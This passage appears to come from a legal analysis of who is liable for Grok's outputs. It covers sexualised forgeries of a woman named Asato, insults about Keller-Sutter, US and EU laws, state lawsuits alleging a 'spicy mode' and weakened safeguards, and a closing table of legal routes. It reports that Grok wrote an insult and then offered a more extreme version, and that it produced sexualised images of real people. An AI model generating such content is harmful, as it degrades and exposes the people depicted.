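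The Act covers only some of what Grok produced. It does not cover text. An image has to show nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most pictures of people in bikinis, and a forgery has to be so realistic that a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. If SpaceXSI is right that the remaining images of Asato are obviously fake, similar pictures of an American politician would fall outside the Act. It is also unclear who "publishes" a picture when a user tags Grok and the bot posts the result.

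An amendment to the European Union's AI Act has banned AI nudification apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse since 2 December 2026. The ban applies to the tools, whereas the American Take It Down Act applies to publication. It clearly covers an app made only to undress people, but it is too new for courts to have settled how it applies to a general image tool that refuses many such requests. Neither law covers written insults, so a sexist roast that breaks no other law remains lawful in the EU.

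### Whether Grok is a neutral tool

SpaceXSI puts the main responsibility on users, both in Asato's case and in its reply to the American states, where it called for users to be prosecuted. In July 2026, while still called xAI, it also sued a man in the United States whom it accused of misusing Grok to create images of child sexual abuse. Claims Journal describes this as one of the first such cases by an AI company.

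This position has merit because a developer cannot foresee every request, and someone who works hard to defeat a safeguard deserves most of the blame for the result. If developers were liable for every rude sentence that users extracted, they would probably make their models refuse a lot of satire too.

Still, Grok differs from a neutral tool such as a word processor, whose user has to think of the insult. Grok wrote the insult about Keller-Sutter and then offered a more extreme version. In *Suddeth*, Meta's tools counted as neutral because they spread content that the scammers had chosen, whereas a chatbot determines much of the content itself.

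The states also allege that the company made its choices for profit. Virginia says it removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to win users for a "lagging product". Its lawsuit also cites published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent", which set few limits on sexual content. Like AI Forensics, Virginia argues that X's January paywall made the abuse profitable without stopping it. These are allegations, but the spicy mode and the paywall are public facts, and they make it hard to blame the abuse on outsiders alone.

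The company's own defence also weakens the comparison with a neutral tool. The company says its classifiers screen every image request and check every output. If so, it decides which pictures Grok may produce, even though it doesn't choose what users ask for. This should not count against it too heavily, since a law that punished companies for having filters would encourage them to have none. It would be fairer to judge the company on whether it took reasonable precautions against abuse it could foresee. It would then have a better defence if a user had found an obscure trick than if the user had just asked for a woman in a bikini.

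A court can hold the user responsible for the request and the company responsible for a careless design, just as a reckless driver and the maker of faulty brakes can both be liable for one crash. Suing the user therefore does not determine whether the company is liable.

The table lists the main ways to hold each party responsible.

| Party | Legal basis | Main obstacle | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
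| User who publishes an insult | Swiss law on insult and defamation | Showing that posting Grok's words is the user's own attack | Keller-Sutter's complaint |
| User who makes illegal images | Civil claim by the developer | Identifying the user | xAI's suit of July 2026 |
| Developer, for a false statement | US defamation law | Proving fault when no employee saw the text | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
| Developer, for sexualised images | English privacy and data protection law | Whether an obvious fake can breach privacy, and who controlled the data | Asato's claim against xAI |
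| Developer and platform, for safety promises | US state consumer protection law | Proving that the promises misled consumers | Virginia and Oregon lawsuits |
| Platform, for a user's post | Swiss law on failure to prevent publication | The author is liable first | Keller-Sutter's complaint |
| Platform, for spreading a user's content | US civil claims | Immunity under Section 230 | *Suddeth v. Meta* |
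| Platform, for poor control of risks | Online Safety Act and Digital Services Act | Lawful insults mostly fall outside both | Ofcom and European Commission investigations |
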